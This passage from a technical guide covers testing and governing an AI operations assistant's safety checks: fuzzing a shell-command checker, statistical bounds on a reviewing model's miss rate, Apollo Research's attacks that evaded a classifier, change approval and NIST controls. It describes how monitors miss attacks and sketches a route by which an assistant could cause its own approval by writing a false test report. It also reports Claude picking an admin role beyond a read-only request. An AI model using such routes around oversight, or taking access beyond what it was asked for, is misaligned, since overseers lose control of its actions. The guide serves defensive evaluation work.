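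The comparison for web-3 makes the same assumption, because it gives a verdict for one command at a time. This is valid only if the checker splits each script into the same commands as the shell does. A tester can look for differences with generated scripts:

```text
repeat many times:
    script = a random script that combines quotes, variables,
             wildcards, loops, redirections and nested commands
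    if the checker refuses the script:
        count the refusal and continue
    predicted = the commands and files that the checker found
    actual    = what the shell starts and opens on a disposable host
    if actual contains anything that predicted lacks:
        save the script as a failure
```

On the disposable host, a harmless stand-in replaces every program. Each stand-in records the name and arguments it was called with, then reports success or failure at random, so that the shell sometimes follows each branch after `&&` or `||`. Commands built into the shell don't call a stand-in, so the tester also needs the shell's own trace or a record of its system calls.

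The only dangerous difference is a command that the shell starts but the checker missed, because no rule examined it. If the checker predicts a command that the shell never starts, the worst result is an unnecessary question. The tester should shorten each failing script to the smallest version that still fails, then add it to the corpus.

The test must use the same shell and version as the account on web-3, and send the scripts over SSH if the assistant does. It can't cover shell features that the generator never produces, so it is safest for the checker to refuse them.

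### How many cases are enough

A reviewing model makes mistakes at some rate, so a tester has to estimate that rate from a sample. Suppose the model misses a share *p* of dangerous commands. If the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

```text
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
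p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

| Dangerous cases with no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect score on 30 commands doesn't rule out a model that misses one in eleven. To claim a miss rate below 1%, a tester needs about 300 cases with no misses, 473 with one miss, or 628 with two. The tester should choose the number of cases before starting, because adding cases until the result looks good makes the claimed upper limit on the miss rate too low.

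In March, Anthropic reported nine misses among 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30% for the miss rate. If a new version missed four of 52, its range would be about 3% to 18%. The ranges overlap so much that chance could explain the improvement.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the dangerous commands that will occur. Three hundred variants of ten commands provide little more information than ten cases. Running one case 30 times shows how consistently the model judges it but adds no new case.

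Ordinary use won't supply enough dangerous cases either. At ten dangerous commands a month, as in the earlier example, it would take 30 months to collect 300. So a tester has to write most of them, preferably by changing one detail of a real command, such as the host or the directory. Harmless commands are much easier to find, and a few weeks of logs can give a good estimate of the false alarm rate.

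### Changing the reviewing model

A new version of a reviewing model can do better overall and still miss commands that the old one caught. For example, during a two-week pilot with Anthropic, the British AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past the auto mode classifier, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment it protects.

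Apollo then re-tested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

This result is useful because it comes from a separate set. If Anthropic had tested only on the attacks it had been given, the classifier might have learned to recognise only those attacks. For the same reason, a company that corrects its reviewing model after a failed test needs new cases to measure whether the correction worked. It can add the old cases to the corpus to check whether the fault returns.

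Suppose the old version misses 120 of 1,000 attacks. The new version catches 60 of these but misses about 18 (2%) of the 880 that the old one caught. Total misses fall to about 78, which is a clear improvement, but the 18 new misses might include one that deletes a production database. A reviewer should therefore read every newly missed case instead of looking only at the total.

Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks Apollo used, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the 7%. It also doesn't report whether the stronger classifier blocks more harmless commands. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

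Neither RHEL Lightspeed's documentation of May 2026 nor Red Hat's article on the feature gives any scores for Red Hat's gatekeeper, so a company that uses it has to measure its performance before first use and again after changing its model. RHEL Lightspeed's evaluation suite is a starting point, but the company should add dangerous scripts based on its own servers. RHEL Lightspeed warns that the suite gives only a rough idea of a model's capability and advises against models smaller than those it tested.

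### Trial runs, staged release and rollback

In a trial run, the new policy or reviewing model judges real commands, but the old version still determines which ones run. The assistant records both verdicts, and after two weeks an administrator can read the commands on which they differ. This is a good way to find harmless commands that the new version would block.

Only the first difference in each session is easy to interpret. If the new version would have refused a command, the model would have received an error and might have proposed something else. But the rest of the recorded session follows an approval the new version would not have given.

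Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone used similar steps in a trial in which models turn contracts into network access rules. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* lists four safeguards before a generated policy takes effect: a dry run, human approval of high-risk changes, a controlled rollout and negative testing. In the negative tests, the companies supply conflicting or incomplete data to find weaknesses in the AI's decisions. For web-3, a tester could supply a disk report that contradicts the log and check that the assistant asks for help before deleting anything.

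A staged release limits the number of machines that a missed fault can affect. The new version might run on a test host first, then for a week on one server that the company can easily rebuild, and then on web-1, web-2 and web-3, one at a time. The company should decide beforehand what will stop the release, such as a command that appears in the audit records but not in the assistant's log. It shouldn't treat a week without incidents as proof of a low miss rate, since there may have been only two or three dangerous commands that week.

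In a NIST report, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say that best practices and validated methods for monitoring AI systems after deployment are still at an early stage.

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works best if the company releases the policy, prompts, model version, parser and package as one numbered set, because nobody has tested an old policy with a new parser. The old set should also pass the current corpus, or the rollback may bring back a fault that someone has since fixed. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the assistant can run with only its read-only tools until the company has tested a replacement. Neither measure undoes commands that the faulty version has already run.

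### Who approves a change

Someone other than the author should approve each change. For a policy or sudo rule, the approver should be responsible for the affected server and know, for example, what the backup directory on web-3 contains. The approver should see the list of changed verdicts and the test results. Like the facts in an approval prompt, both must come from ordinary code, not from the assistant.

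The assistant must not approve changes to its own limits. If it could change the rule for deletions from "ask" to "allow", the claim that it can't change web-3 without approval would be false, even if every command followed the rules. Text from a stranger in the nginx log could also lead the model to propose a broader rule and then justify approving it. Even without an attacker, a model that misses a problem when writing a rule may miss it again in review.

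Anthropic describes a case from its own work in which Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode's classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Anthropic mentions no other safeguard that would have stopped the action if Claude had been the only reviewer of its own choice.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that ordinary permission reviews can miss the power to approve. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to grant that access to someone else. Parisel proposes a graph of which agents can influence each other, either directly or by writing something the other reads. The graph links two agents when their combined rights reach further apart than a threshold set by the company.

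On web-3, such a graph could show an indirect route to approval. Suppose a second agent releases policy changes whenever a test report shows no failures, and the assistant can write to the directory that holds the reports. The assistant has no permission to approve anything, but it can cause an approval by writing a false report. The paper illustrates its method with an invented company and presents the graph as a screening tool. A link therefore marks a connection worth investigating and doesn't prove that one agent controls another.

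The assistant can still help prepare changes by drafting a rule, explaining why the old one blocked a repair and suggesting test cases. Its account needs permission to submit a proposal, but not to merge it, edit the expected verdicts or run the release. A second model can review the draft, preferably one from a different developer, since models from the same family may miss the same mistakes.

A company with only one administrator can't fully separate these roles. That administrator could ask an outside contractor to review changes that widen access, or wait a day and reread the comparison before releasing them. For an urgent repair at night, a temporary rule that expires in the morning is safer than a permanent one that someone intends to review later.

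### What NIST asks for

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* includes general rules for changing a computer system. US federal agencies must use this catalogue of controls, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. Its rules for changes are older than operations assistants but fit them well. Three of its controls matter most when an assistant changes.

| Control | What the organisation has to do | On web-3 |
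|---|---|---|
| CM-3, configuration change control | Decide which kinds of change it controls; review, approve, document and monitor them | Apply the change table and keep the results |
| CM-4, impact analyses | Work out how a change affects security and privacy | Find the evidence that the change makes out of date |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | Let only qualified and authorised people start changes | Keep the assistant's account out of the release process |

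CM-3, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces, leaves each organisation to decide which types of change to control. This is the easiest step to get wrong with an operations assistant. A company may control changes to sudoers but treat the system prompt as ordinary text and the model version as the provider's responsibility. It should control all nine kinds of change in the table above.

The catalogue also has optional additions, including one for CM-4 that concerns a separate test environment, according to Open Security Architecture. Open Security Architecture's *CM-03 Configuration Change Control*, apparently an older version of CM-3, includes automated mechanisms that block a change until the necessary approvals arrive. The assistant's release system should enforce this block so that nobody has to remember to wait.

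The October 2026 guidance is more specific to agents but voluntary. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, mainly for organisations that train or test agents, though companies that use agents can apply it too. As National Law Review describes it, the guidance recommends doing a structured risk assessment before deployment and keeping agents away from the programs and logs used to monitor them. After an incident, an organisation should rebuild from verified copies of the software and confirm that logging, network limits, permissions and the shutdown mechanism work before restarting the agent.

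Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, so it excludes prompt injection. That may be sensible for studying why models depart from their instructions, but a company that used the definition in its own reviews would fail to add injected commands to its corpus. For web-3, any harmful command should lead to a new test, whatever caused it.

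Later that month, NIST published ten principles for managing the identities of agents. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles call for temporary and revocable access, logs the agent can't alter, and a separation between what an agent may do and what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

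NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which uses the US government's new term for AI, lists separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents. On 20 October 2026 both overlays were still proposals, and the only outline available for download covered predictive AI. Until the agent overlays appear, each company must decide for itself how CM-3 applies to a prompt, a tool description or a new model.
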